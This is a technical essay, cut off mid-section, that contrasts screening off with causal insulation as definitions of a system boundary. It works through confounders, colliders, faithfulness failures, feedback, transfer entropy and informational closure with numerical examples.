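# Screening Off and Causal Insulation: Two Definitions of a Boundary

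## Two meanings of "separated by a boundary"

A boundary divides a system from its surroundings, as a membrane divides a cell from the fluid around it. Two definitions make this idea exact. The first concerns information, and it requires that an observer who already knows the state of the boundary can learn nothing more about the inside by looking outside. The second concerns influence, and it requires that no one acting outside can change the inside while the boundary stays as it is. A boundary can meet either definition and fail the other, although authors often treat the two as one, which does no harm in simple cases.

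A person is asleep in a closed room, and a street lamp outside shines on its only window. The wall, including the window, can separate the sleeper from the lamp in two senses. It separates them in terms of information if an observer who already knows exactly how bright the pane is would learn nothing more about whether the person is awake by finding out whether the lamp is on. To test whether it separates them in terms of influence, an experimenter would cover the pane with a panel of constant brightness, switch the lamp on and off, and check that the person wakes equally often either way.

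The observer and the experimenter can disagree. If the same timer controls the lamp and the bedside alarm clock, the state of the lamp is evidence about the sleeper whatever the pane looks like, even though the lamp doesn't wake the sleeper.

V stands for the inside (the sleeper), E for the outside (the lamp) and B for the boundary (the pane). Lowercase letters stand for their particular values, and p stands for probability.

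### Seeing a value and setting it

The difference between the observer and the experimenter shows up most plainly with a barometer. Low air pressure makes the needle drop and also brings storms, while the needle has no influence on the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) works through a case of the same shape, in which a potassium deficiency makes a woman eat bananas and also gives her migraines. With its numbers carried over to the weather, pressure is low on 20% of days. On those days the needle reads low with probability 0.9 and, independently, a storm comes with probability 0.9. On all other days each of the two has probability 0.1. A thousand typical days then look like this:

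| | Needle low, storm | Needle low, no storm | Needle high, storm | Needle high, no storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure low | 162 | 18 | 18 | 2 |
| Pressure high | 8 | 72 | 72 | 648 |

Dividing every count by 1,000 gives the joint distribution, which assigns a probability to each combination of values. This distribution is also called the observational distribution because nobody has interfered with the system.

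Conditioning means keeping only the days that match what one has learned and recalculating the proportions. Storms come on 260 of the 1,000 days, so p(storm) = 0.26. The needle also reads low on 260 days, and 170 of those are stormy. The probability of a storm given a low needle, written p(storm | needle low), is therefore about 0.65, which makes a low needle good evidence of a storm.

The needle's drop stops being evidence of a storm once the observer knows the pressure. On low-pressure days the chance of a storm is 180 in 200, or 0.9, and it is the same whether the needle dropped (162 in 180) or not (18 in 20). On high-pressure days the chance is 0.1 whatever the needle does. Needle and storm are therefore conditionally independent given the pressure. Equivalently, pressure "screens off" the storm from the needle, a term Hans Reichenbach introduced in a 1956 book, according to the Stanford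 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997).

Conditional independence either holds or fails, and real data seldom satisfy it exactly, so it helps to have a measure of how far off one is. Conditional mutual information does this job:

I(V; E | B) = Σ p(v, e, b) log₂ [ p(v, e | b) / ( p(v | b) p(e | b) ) ]

For each combination of values, the fraction compares how often v and e occur together, given b, with how often they would if they were independent given b. The sum averages the logarithm of that fraction over all combinations. If the logarithms are to base 2, the result is in bits, where one bit is the information gained from a fair coin toss. The result is zero exactly when V and E are conditionally independent given B. The needle and the storm share about 0.19 bits if we ignore the pressure, and 0 bits given the pressure.

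Conditioning on a boundary can increase the dependence between inside and outside. In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) simulated chemical spots that grow and divide somewhat like cells, and defined each spot's boundary as the flow of chemicals across its edge. Conditioning on that flow raised the measured dependence by 73%. Pearson attributes the increase to the flow being a joint effect of both sides. Learning a boundary's state is therefore quite different from intervening to fix it.

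The table of days cannot reveal what would happen if somebody pushed the needle down by hand. To answer that, one needs a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. Here one arrow runs from pressure to needle and another from pressure to storm, and the joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable:

p(pressure) × p(needle | pressure) × p(storm | pressure)

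An intervention sets a variable from outside the system and cuts it off from its usual causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes it as do(x). In the graph, do(needle low) deletes the arrow into the needle. In the product, it deletes the factor p(needle | pressure) and leaves the other factors unchanged. The probability of a storm therefore stays at 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, whereas seeing a low needle without intervening raises it to 0.65.

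Not every manipulation is an intervention in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who checks the air pressure and then sets the dial to match it. The experimenter acts freely, but the dial reading is still correlated with the storm. Letting a randomizing device choose the setting removes this correlation. An intervention must also affect the outcome only through the variable it sets. If an experimenter kicks the bedroom wall on the way to the lamp switch, the kick could affect the outcome too, so the experiment shows little about the lamp.

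### The two definitions

Screening off is a condition on the observational distribution. B screens off V from E when

p(v | b, e) = p(v | b)

for all values v, b and e such that b and e sometimes occur together. Causal insulation is a condition on what happens under intervention. V is causally insulated from E by B when

p(v | do(b), do(e)) = p(v | do(b), do(e′))

for all values v and b and every pair of outside values e and e′. In words: while somebody holds the boundary fixed, no intervention on the outside changes the probabilities of the inside.

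Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, compare an equivalent pair of conditions, one about observing E after observing B and one about setting E after setting B. They point out two differences besides the change of verb. First, insulation covers combinations of values that the undisturbed system never produces. If the pane is bright exactly when the lamp is on, an observer will never see a dark pane beside a lit lamp, but an experimenter can board up the window and light the lamp, and insulation covers that case too. Second, insulation has a direction, while screening off is symmetric. If E gives no information about V once B is known, then V gives none about E either. But if the person in the room has a radio transmitter and no receiver, the room can affect the street by bypassing the wall, while the street cannot affect the room that way.

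Screening off has a large literature under the name "Markov blankets". A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off the inside from everything else, and much of the theory of living systems discussed later relies on this idea. Many authors reserve the name for the smallest such set. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) follows that usage and lists the members of a single variable's blanket in a graph: the variable's parents, its children, and the children's other parents. *The nonequilibrium statistical mechanics of Markov interacting particles* (2026) defines a "Markov boundary" purely in terms of probability, as any B such that two subsystems are independent given B.

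It is easy to slide from conditional independence into causal language. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati, 2026), which applies the concept of a blanket to product design, defines a blanket by conditional independence and then describes the surface of a cup as the place "through which all causal influence between interior and exterior must pass". Conditional independence alone does not support this claim about insulation. The claim is justified only because the underlying model also makes a causal assumption, that inside and outside have no direct coupling in the equations of motion.

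### Influence that goes through the boundary

Neither definition requires that the outside have no effect on the inside. A person buys a window so that the street can have some effect, and an animal whose skin and eyes let nothing through would soon starve. A much stronger condition is total isolation, under which

p(v | do(e)) = p(v | do(e′))

for all values, with the boundary free to respond to the outside as it normally does. A sealed bunker comes close to this, and a bedroom with a window does not.

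Statisticians draw the same line between a total effect and a controlled direct effect. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates it with a birth-control pill that doctors suspect of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, and pregnancy itself promotes thrombosis, so the total effect of the pill mixes a harmful direct route with a protective indirect one. To measure the direct route alone, one holds pregnancy fixed and varies the pill. If E is the pill, B pregnancy and V thrombosis, the controlled direct effect is

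p(V=1 | do(E=1), do(B=b)) − p(V=1 | do(E=0), do(B=b))

Total isolation requires the total effect to be zero. Causal insulation requires the controlled direct effect to be zero for every setting b of the boundary, so testing one setting is not enough. In another of Pearl's cases, a treatment works on a patient only in the presence of aspirin. An experimenter who holds aspirin at zero will find no effect, while one who holds it at an ordinary dose will find that the treatment works. Similarly, a wall that insulates when the window is dark may not insulate when the window is bright.

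The chain E → B → V is the smallest system in which we can check all three conditions by hand. The street lamp is on (E=1) on half of all nights. The pane matches the lamp with probability 0.9, so it is usually bright (B=1) when the lamp is on and dark when the lamp is off. The sleeper matches the pane with probability 0.9, and is usually awake (V=1) when the pane is bright.

The pane screens off the sleeper from the lamp. The probability that the lamp is on and the pane is bright is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the probability that the person is also awake is 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405, so p(V=1 | B=1, E=1) = 0.405 / 0.45 = 0.9. With the lamp off and the pane bright, these probabilities are 0.05 and 0.045, which again gives 0.9. When the pane is dark, the person is awake with probability 0.1 whether the lamp is on or off, so I(V; E | B) is zero.

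The sleeper is also causally insulated from the lamp. Once an experimenter fixes the pane at bright, the person is awake with probability 0.9, whatever anyone does to the lamp.

If we instead leave the pane alone and switch the lamp on, V = 1 when the light reaches the pane and the person matches it, with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or when both steps fail and the errors cancel, with probability 0.1 × 0.1. So p(V=1 | do(E=1)) = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, up from 0.5 when nobody interferes. Switching the lamp off lowers it to 0.18. Although the boundary screens off the inside perfectly, it does not shield it, because anyone who can reach the lamp switch can still decide, on most nights, whether the person sleeps.

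The observational distribution of the chain is not enough to determine whether the lamp has any effect at all. Suppose the light comes from a panel built into the window, bright on half of all nights. The sleeper matches the panel with probability 0.9, and a sensor outside makes the street lamp match it with probability 0.9. The arrows now run E ← B → V. The combination of lamp on, panel bright and person awake still has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405, and the other seven combinations also have the same probabilities as in the chain. But switching the lamp by hand now leaves p(V=1) at 0.5. An observer with unlimited data on E, B and V could not tell the two bedrooms apart without further knowledge, such as which event comes first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a chain, the same chain reversed, and a common cause in the middle all imply the same pattern of dependence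 and independence.

If the wall instead has a hole, the sleeper responds directly to the lamp on one night in ten and to the pane on the other nights, this time without error. When the pane is bright, the person is awake with probability 1 if the lamp is on and 0.9 if it is off. Because the lamp has no hidden causes here, these probabilities are the same whether one observes the lamp and pane or sets them. The pane therefore fails to separate the lamp from the sleeper under both definitions, and the conditional mutual information between lamp and sleeper given the pane is about 0.03 bits.

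One might hope that the definitions always agree like this. Ay and Polani proved a limited result of the kind. If B screens off V from E under every choice of probabilities that a given causal graph allows, then V is also causally insulated from E under every choice. An actual system comes with one set of probabilities, however, so screening off in a single body of data falls short of what the theorem requires. The converse fails even for whole graphs. That leaves room for two mixed combinations, which neither the chain nor the wall with a hole exhibits:

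| | V is causally insulated from E | V is not causally insulated from E |
|---|---|---|
| B screens off V from E | The chain: the lamp acts on the sleeper only through the pane | Mixed: the outside can act on the inside past the boundary, but the observational distribution shows no sign of it |
| B does not screen off V from E | Mixed: the outside is evidence about the inside beyond what the boundary reveals, but cannot act on it past the boundary | The wall with a hole: the lamp acts on the sleeper past the pane, and the data show it |

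## Confounders, colliders and cancellation, 1956 to 2000

A boundary can satisfy either definition without satisfying the other. A shared cause or effect can make the inside and outside dependent even when the inside is causally insulated. An outside influence can also bypass the boundary without changing the observational distribution, if something else exactly offsets it. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists worked out these cases over about half a century, mostly while asking when a correlation is evidence of a cause.

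### Reichenbach's common cause principle

Reichenbach died in 1953 and left *The Direction of Time* unfinished. His wife Maria edited the manuscript, and it appeared in 1956. It contains a principle about correlated events, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) sets out in detail. Suppose that an outside event E and an inside event V happen together more often than they would by chance, so that p(V and E) > p(V) p(E), and that neither causes the other. According to the principle, they then have an earlier common cause U that meets four conditions:

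p(V and E | U) = p(V | U) p(E | U)

p(V and E | not U) = p(V | not U) p(E | not U)

p(V | U) > p(V | not U)

p(E | U) > p(E | not U)

The two equations mean that V and E are independent once one knows whether U happened. The two inequalities mean that U makes each of them more likely. Together the four conditions entail the correlation, which is why Reichenbach thought the common cause explained it.

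His example is a touring theatre company whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. In the encyclopedia's version, the food is tainted on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on the others. Each is therefore ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. The excess disappears when the nights with tainted food and the other nights are considered separately. Even when both actors are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is only about 0.88. The principle therefore supports a conclusion about why the illnesses are correlated in general, but doesn't establish what happened on a particular night.

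Knowing a common cause removes the correlation between its effects only if the cause is known in enough detail. Wesley Salmon offered an apparent counterexample from pool. A player may sink two balls with one shot, and learning that one ball dropped makes it more likely that the other did, even if we already know that the cue ball hit something. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, in *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993), reply that "there was a collision" is too coarse a description of the cause. Given the exact momentum of the cue ball, the two outcomes would be independent. Similarly, if a boundary registers an outside cause only roughly, the unregistered detail can still correlate inside with outside.

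### A shared cause

A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which correlates them although neither influences the other. The timer that controls both the street lamp and the sleeper's alarm clock is a confounder. Let the timer U be on or off with equal probability, like a fair coin, and let the lamp E and the sleeper V each copy it with probability 0.9. If the lamp is on, the timer is on with probability 0.9, so

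p(V=1 | E=1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

An experimenter who switches the lamp by hand disconnects it from the timer. Then p(V=1 | do(E=1)) = p(V=1 | do(E=0)) = 0.5. The sleeper is insulated from the lamp, and would be even without a wall.

We now add a pane B that matches the lamp with probability 0.9, as before, and blindfold the sleeper so that the pane has no effect on the sleeper either. If an observer already knows the state of the lamp, the pane's brightness does not help predict whether the sleeper is awake, because the probability is 0.82 with the lamp on and 0.18 with it off, whether the pane is bright or dark. Lamp and sleeper share about 0.32 bits if we ignore the pane, and about 0.12 bits given the pane. For the wall with a hole, where the lamp did act on the sleeper past the pane, they shared about 0.03 bits given the pane. Anyone who measured a boundary's failure by conditional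 mutual information would therefore judge the perfectly insulated room to be more than three times as bad as the leaky one.

A boundary that recorded the timer exactly would screen off the sleeper, but an imperfect record would not. Suppose the window carries an indicator light that matches the timer with probability 0.9. When the indicator is on, the person is awake with probability 0.89 if the lamp is on and 0.5 if the lamp is off. The lamp remains informative because it helps the observer judge whether the indicator is right.

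### A shared effect

A collider is a common effect of two variables, so called because two arrows meet at it. Conditioning on a collider can make independent causes dependent. Suppose a chime on the bedroom door sounds (B=1) if the person inside presses a button (V=1), a visitor outside presses one (E=1), or both do. Each decides by tossing a fair coin, so E and V are independent, and B = E OR V.

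The four combinations of E and V are equally likely. Hearing the chime rules out the one in which nobody pressed. In two of the remaining three, the person inside pressed, so p(V=1 | B=1) = 2/3. If the listener then learns that the visitor pressed, this probability falls to 1/2, because the visitor's press already explains the sound. If the listener instead learns that the visitor did not press, it rises to 1. Inside and outside are independent, but they share about 0.19 bits of information conditional on the boundary.

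An experimenter could instead make the chime sound by connecting it to a battery. The sound would then carry no information about the buttons, and p(V=1 | do(B=1)) would stay at 1/2 whatever the visitor did. The visitor has no effect on the person inside under any conditions, so even total isolation holds, but the boundary fails to screen off the inside.

Pearl (1988) illustrated the same pattern with a car that will not start. A dead battery and an empty tank are independent faults, but a driver who finds that the battery is fine has more reason to suspect the tank. Boundaries are especially prone to this pattern because the inside and outside usually both act on them. For example, both sides affect the chemical flow across the edge of Pearson's simulated spots.

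Colliders also explain why a variable's Markov blanket includes its children's other parents. Pearl introduced the term in his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. On his definition, as *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies* (2024) recounts it, a variable can have several blankets, since adding a variable to a blanket yields another one. The smallest kind is called a Markov boundary. In a causal graph, a variable's parents, its children and the children's other parents form a blanket.

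A variable's Markov blanket includes its parents and children because they carry information about the variable that nothing else supplies. The other parents of a child are included because the child is. In the chime example, B depends directly on V, so any blanket of V must contain B. Knowing B makes E informative about V, so the blanket must contain E as well. The visitor's button is therefore part of the Markov blanket of the person inside the room, even though it is outside the room and neither affects that person nor is affected by them.

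Insulation requires a different set of variables, the parents of V. Every other influence on V passes through them, so holding them fixed insulates V from everything else. In the example V has no parents, so an experimenter has nothing to hold fixed. Pearl's blanket is the set of variables one must know to predict V as well as possible, and it can include variables other than V's parents. A theorist who takes an organism's smallest blanket to be its physical edge would have to include in that edge any outside object that acts on the same things as the organism does.

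### From causal graphs to probabilities

Pearl defines a blanket using only probabilities. Drawing causal conclusions from this definition requires assumptions that connect probabilities with causal graphs. Spirtes and colleagues stated the two assumptions that became standard.

The causal Markov condition applies to a graph that includes every common cause of its variables. Under this condition, each variable, given its parents, is independent of all the variables it does not influence, directly or indirectly. Equivalently, the joint distribution is the product of each variable's probability given its parents, as in the barometer example.

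The condition lets us infer independences from the graph. It therefore also lets us infer that if two variables are dependent, one influences the other or they have a common cause. Reichenbach's principle follows from it. But the condition never implies that two variables are dependent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. A graph with an arrow from E to V is compatible with data in which E and V are independent.

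The condition provably holds whenever each variable is a function of its parents and a random disturbance, and the disturbances are independent of one another. The encyclopedia cautions that assuming independence for disturbances with no common cause is much the same as assuming the principle itself. The philosopher Elliott Sober objected that bread prices in Britain and the sea level in Venice have both risen for centuries, and so are correlated without a common cause. Spirtes and colleagues answer that such a record mixes many different populations, one for each time. When a boundary is tested on a long recording, an inside and an outside that both drift will likewise look dependent for no causal reason.

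Working out by hand which independences follow from a graph is laborious. Pearl found a rule, d-separation, which picks out exactly those that follow from the causal Markov condition. One examines every path between E and V, ignoring the direction of the arrows. The set B blocks a path if at least one of these holds:

- the path has a variable in B that is not a collider on that path;
- the path has a collider such that neither the collider nor anything it influences, directly or indirectly, is in B.

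If B blocks every path between V and E, it d-separates them, and V and E are independent given B. Spirtes and colleagues compare the paths to pipes and the variables to valves. Conditioning on a collider opens its valve, which is otherwise closed, while conditioning on any other variable closes a valve that was open. Conditioning on something the collider influences also opens the collider's valve. If the chime's sound trips a recorder, for example, an observer who hears nothing but later checks the recorder will also find the two buttons dependent.

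Insulation has a simpler rule, which Niemiro (2024) calls u-separation in *Probabilistic and Graphical Models of Causality*. All directed paths from E to V, those that follow the arrows all the way, must pass through B. When they all do, interventions on E cannot change V while B is held fixed. Niemiro proves this for graphs with and without feedback loops.

A boundary B that d-separates E from V also u-separates them, because a directed path contains no colliders and B can block it only by containing a variable on it. But a boundary can insulate without screening off, because d-separation also requires B to block paths that carry no influence from E to V. In the timer example, the path E ← U → V stays open because U is missing from B, and in the chime example, the path E → B ← V opens because B is known.

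### Faithfulness and the heater

The second assumption, faithfulness, lets us infer the absence of influence from independence, which the causal Markov condition alone does not. A distribution is faithful to a graph if every conditional independence in it follows from the causal Markov condition applied to that graph. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, summarizes the Markov condition as "no correlation without causation" and faithfulness as "no causation without correlation". Faithfulness also ensures that a variable has only one smallest blanket, according to *Markov Blanket Discovery using Minimum Message Length* (2021).

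If we assume faithfulness, we can infer insulation from screening off. Suppose B screens off V from E. By faithfulness, this independence comes from the graph, so B d-separates E from V. Every directed path from E to V therefore passes through B, and V is causally insulated. Without faithfulness, the argument fails because we can't infer d-separation from the independence.

A heater makes the failure concrete. Let E be the outdoor temperature, H the heating and V the indoor temperature, each as a deviation in degrees from its average. The walls are thin, so

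V = E + H + noise

The heater has an outdoor thermometer and compensates exactly for the outdoor temperature E, so H = −E. The two terms cancel, and the indoor temperature V is just noise. V is therefore independent of E. If we treat the heater as the boundary, V is also independent of E given H, because H determines E. Going by the probabilities alone, V's smallest Markov blanket is empty, although both E and H directly influence V. If an experimenter fixes the heater at some value h, then V = E + h + noise, and a night ten degrees colder makes the room ten degrees colder.

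Here V and E are independent given H only if the thermometer is perfect. Suppose the outdoor temperature has a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the noise in the room has a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the thermometer has random errors of about 0.1 degrees. V is still exactly independent of E when one ignores H. Given H, they share about 0.007 bits, assuming that all the fluctuations follow bell curves. With the heater held fixed, they share about 2.35 bits. The observational measure is more than 300 times smaller because a working heater almost always compensates for the outdoor temperature, so the data contain very few occasions on which the outdoor temperature's influence could show.

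With the imperfect thermometer, E and V are independent in the observational distribution but become dependent given H, which is the pattern of a collider. The only faithful graph is E → H ← V, in which the outdoor and indoor temperatures both influence the heater and neither influences the other. An observer who trusted faithfulness would conclude that the room is perfectly insulated. The philosopher Germund Hesslow's 1976 example of the birth-control pill, whose direct and indirect effects on thrombosis may cancel, has the same structure. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) notes that this failure of faithfulness can't be detected from the independences, since a faithful but wrong graph fits them. Some cancellations along longer routes do leave a detectable contradiction.

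Background knowledge sometimes shows that a graph is wrong. In a table that the statistician Edward Simpson made up in 1951, a treatment seems useless overall, since half of the patients survive with or without it. Yet 62% of treated men survive, compared with 57% of untreated men, and 44% of treated women survive, compared with 40% of untreated women. Spirtes and colleagues show that the only graph faithful to these figures makes treatment and survival causes of the patient's sex. Nobody would accept that graph, but a scientist studying an unfamiliar system may not know enough to reject a wrong one.

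### Is exact cancellation too unlikely to matter?

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be a coincidence. Spirtes and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect for linear models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus a disturbance. The combinations of weights and variances that produce an independence not implied by the graph have measure zero, just as a line has no area. If the weights and variances are drawn from a smooth probability distribution, the probability of an exact cancellation is therefore zero. Spirtes and colleagues expect the same result for variables with finitely many values, but do not prove it.

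Pearl's *Causality* (2000) calls the assumption stability. Wood and Spekkens (2012), in *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations*, call it "no fine-tuning" and require that the independences survive any change in the model's parameters. They quote Pearl's comparison with someone who sees a chair and infers that there is one chair, not two with one exactly hiding the other. Pearl also appeals to the autonomy of causal mechanisms. If the mechanisms are separate, nothing keeps the strength of one matched to the strength of another.

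One objection is that near-cancellations are much more common than exact ones, and finite data cannot distinguish the two. If the heater compensates for 99% of each change outdoors, the correlation between outdoor and indoor temperature is about 0.05. A correlation of that size would reach twice its standard error only after about 1,600 independent daily readings. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) explains that exact cancellations lie on surfaces without volume, but the region close to those surfaces has volume, and every point in it could be mistaken for independence.

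Cancellation can also occur without a heater. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues, 2026) gives a model in which a hidden confounder cancels the correlation that E's effect on V would otherwise produce. Raising the confounder by one unit changes E by a and directly changes V by b, while raising E by one unit changes V by c. If E and the confounder each have a variance of 1, the covariance of E and V is ab + c, which is zero when c = −ab. With a = 0.8, b = 0.5 and c = −0.4, E and V are uncorrelated, although raising E by one unit lowers V by 0.4.

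They propose to replace faithfulness with a graded assumption, on which a weak association implies that the influence is at most moderately strong. They use randomized experiments on similar problems to estimate how weak the association must be and how strong the influence could then be. This is a more credible basis for inference than exact independence, but it cannot establish insulation by observation alone, because somebody must already have intervened on systems of the same kind.

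The other, deeper objection is that cancellation is not a coincidence. A regulator exists to keep something constant, and an engineer or natural selection will adjust its parameters until disturbances have no visible effect. Kennaway argues that control systems in organisms and machines therefore violate faithfulness robustly, and that neither more data nor small changes in the parameters restore the missing correlations. The heater is a poor example because it senses only the outdoor temperature and so cannot correct for an open door. Feedback regulators do much better because they sense the quantity they control.

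This objection seems decisive against any general appeal to measure zero. The theorem holds, but applying it means assuming that nothing selected the parameters for their effect on V. That assumption may be reasonable for barometers and storms, but it is least reasonable for living things, which depend on regulation to survive. Markov blankets were later applied to living things in the free energy principle, a theory of how such systems persist.

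Cancellation can even mislead an experimenter. In an example of Niemiro's, one train leaves Undover and another leaves Andover a minute later in the opposite direction. The first takes one of two tracks at random and the second always takes the other, so they never crash. If an experimenter sets the second train's track, the probability of a crash is 1/2 on either track. Comparing do(e) with do(e′) therefore shows no influence, and the crash counts as insulated from the choice of track. Niemiro's stricter test requires that imposing a value make no difference compared with imposing none, so that p(v | do(b), do(e)) = p(v | do(b)). For the lamp, the chime and the heater, this test gives the same results. It matters wherever the outside normally adjusts to something that also affects the inside, because any intervention breaks that adjustment.

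### Bell correlations

In quantum physics, two outcomes can be dependent even though no signal passes between them and no local common cause screens them off. In a Bell experiment, two distant laboratories each receive one of a pair of particles and choose between two measurements. Neither laboratory's choice changes the probabilities of the other's outcomes, so in this respect each is insulated from the other. In one standard version, quantum theory predicts that the outcomes will match in a specified way with probability about 0.85, while a common cause in the particles' shared past, acting locally and independently of the choices, could achieve at most 0.75 on average. Wood and Spekkens show that classical causal models can reproduce such correlations only by fine-tuning, even if they allow influences faster than light, influences from the future, or a hidden cause that also affects the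 choice of measurement. In a faster-than-light model, one laboratory does influence the other, but the parameters have exactly the values that prevent anyone from using the influence to send a message. Spirtes and colleagues concede that the causal Markov condition appears to fail in these experiments unless one gives up locality. They keep it for other systems because, they argue, without it a dependence between treatment and outcome would never call for a causal explanation, and experiments would be pointless.

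## Feedback and measures of influence over time, 1969 to 2016

Influences often run in loops across a boundary. For example, a cold room makes its thermostat turn up the heating, and the heating warms the room. The rules that connect causal graphs with screening off assume that a graph has no such loops.

When variables influence each other in a loop, the product of one factor per variable may not be a joint distribution. Suppose V and B influence each other, and each matches the other with probability 0.9. Then p(V | B) × p(B | V) is 0.81 for each of the two combinations in which they agree and 0.01 for each of the two in which they differ. These add up to 1.64, so they cannot be the probabilities of the four combinations. The causal Markov condition doesn't help, because it concerns only variables that a given variable does not influence, and here each influences the other.

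Unrolling the feedback loop in time removes it. Each variable gets a separate copy for every time step, so Vₜ is the inside at step t and Vₜ₊₁ is the inside one step later. If the steps are short enough, every influence takes at least one step, and all arrows run from earlier copies to later ones. The unrolled graph then has no loops, so d-separation applies again.

Unrolling also turns the boundary into many variables, and whether it screens off V from E depends on which of them the observer knows. Suppose B is a fresh toss of a fair coin at each step, and V and E both copy the previous toss. Without time steps, the graph is E ← B → V, and B screens off V from E. With time steps, Vₜ and Eₜ both equal Bₜ₋₁, and Bₜ is independent of them. Vₜ and Eₜ therefore share one bit of information given Bₜ and none given Bₜ₋₁, although neither influences the other.

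A snapshot of the boundary can screen off the inside better when the boundary changes slowly, which makes this problem harder to notice. If B keeps its previous value with probability 0.9 at each step, V and E share 0.47 bits given the present B. If it keeps its value with probability 0.99, they share only 0.08 bits. When V and E respond to still older values of B, the observer needs a longer record. Some later definitions, such as causal blankets, condition on histories for this reason.

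### Granger causality and transfer entropy

In 1969 the economist Clive Granger proposed a test of influence based on histories, building on Norbert Wiener's work on prediction. Write Vᵗ for the whole history of V up to step t, and likewise for B and E. In the general form that Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, give, E does not Granger-cause V, relative to B, if

p(vₜ₊₁ | vᵗ, bᵗ, eᵗ) = p(vₜ₊₁ | vᵗ, bᵗ)

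at every step. The practical version compares two forecasts of Vₜ₊₁, one from the histories of V and B and one that also uses the history of E. If the second has a smaller mean squared error, E Granger-causes V. The result depends on which other series the forecaster includes.

Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, made a similar comparison with probabilities in place of forecast errors, so that it also covers nonlinear influences. The transfer entropy from E to V is

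T(E→V) = Σ p(vₜ₊₁, vᵗ, eᵗ) log₂ [ p(vₜ₊₁ | vᵗ, eᵗ) / p(vₜ₊₁ | vᵗ) ]

Transfer entropy is the conditional mutual information I(Vₜ₊₁; Eᵗ | Vᵗ), the number of bits that E's history adds to a prediction of the next V from V's own history. In practice, researchers use only the last few steps of each history. If all variables follow bell curves, the transfer entropy is half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the two forecast errors, so the two tests agree.

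Schreiber wanted to separate information that two systems exchange from information that they share because of a common past. In one test of transfer entropy, he simulated a ring of 100 sites, each responding only to itself and to its neighbour on one side. At weak coupling, the mutual information between one site and its neighbour's next state was indistinguishable from zero in both directions. The transfer entropy was positive in the direction of the coupling and zero in the other. Schreiber also analysed the heart and breathing rates of a sleeping patient with apnoea, and found more transfer from heart to breath than the reverse over a wide range of resolutions. He cautioned that both might be responding to a common trigger.

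For a boundary, the natural quantity also conditions on the boundary's history:

I(Vₜ₊₁; Eᵗ | Vᵗ, Bᵗ)

Transfer entropy from E to V is zero exactly when E does not Granger-cause V relative to B, and Andrew Critch's later measure of infiltration is of the same type. Since this is a screening-off condition on the unrolled graph, confounders affect it as they affect any other such condition. If E copies the coin one step late, as before, and V copies it two steps late, then each Vₜ₊₁ equals Eₜ, and the transfer entropy from E to V is one bit per step even though E does not influence V. Conditioning on the coin's history as well reduces the transfer entropy to zero, but only an observer who has recorded the coin can do that.

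### Informational closure

Transfer entropy can also be zero when there is influence. In 2006 Nils Bertschinger, Eckehard Olbrich, Nihat Ay and Jürgen Jost gave a name to systems that receive no transfer. As Biehl and Kanai (2020), in *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*, explain the idea, a system is informationally closed if its environment's past adds nothing to a prediction of the system from its own past. A stone in a sealed box is closed trivially, because the environment's past has no bearing on the stone. Closure is non-trivial if the environment's past does help to predict the system, but the system's own past already contains everything that it could contribute. The measure is a difference:

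I(Vₜ₊₁; Eᵗ) − I(Vₜ₊₁; Eᵗ | Vₜ)

Bertschinger and colleagues had cognitive systems in mind. Such a system might reduce the flow of information from its environment by modelling it, because whatever the model predicts correctly is not new information to the system.

The simplest case of non-trivial closure involves no cognition. E alternates between 0 and 1, starting from either with equal probability, and V copies E one step late. V therefore alternates too. Its present value predicts its next value with certainty, so the transfer entropy is zero, while E and the next V share one bit. The measure of non-trivial closure is then one bit, its highest possible value for a two-valued V. Yet E determines V completely, and setting E to 0 makes the next V equal to 0. An observer never notices this influence because E never stops alternating.

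Schreiber's ring of sites produced the same situation. At one coupling strength, it settled into a pattern that alternated in both time and space. The mutual information between neighbours was one bit and the transfer entropy was zero, "as desired", since the sites neither produced nor exchanged any information. Zero is the correct amount of new information, but it is wrong as a measure of influence, because each site was still responding to its neighbour.

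If E breaks its rhythm by repeating its previous value on one step in a hundred, the transfer entropy rises to only 0.08 bits per step, although E still determines V completely.

A system can also model its environment well without ever becoming closed. Biehl and Kanai studied a learner that updates its beliefs about a random source by counting the outcomes. For a fair coin, the measure of non-trivial closure is about 3.4 bits after 100 tosses and 6.7 bits after 10,000, and grows without limit. But each toss changes the count in a way that can't be predicted from earlier counts, so the transfer entropy stays at one bit per step. Transfer entropy is therefore low only if the environment is predictable and the system predicts it.

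### Information flow under intervention

Ay and Polani proposed a measure that replaces observation with intervention. The information flow from E to V, with B imposed, is

Σ p(b) p(e | do(b)) p(v | do(b), do(e)) log₂ [ p(v | do(b), do(e)) / q(v | b) ]

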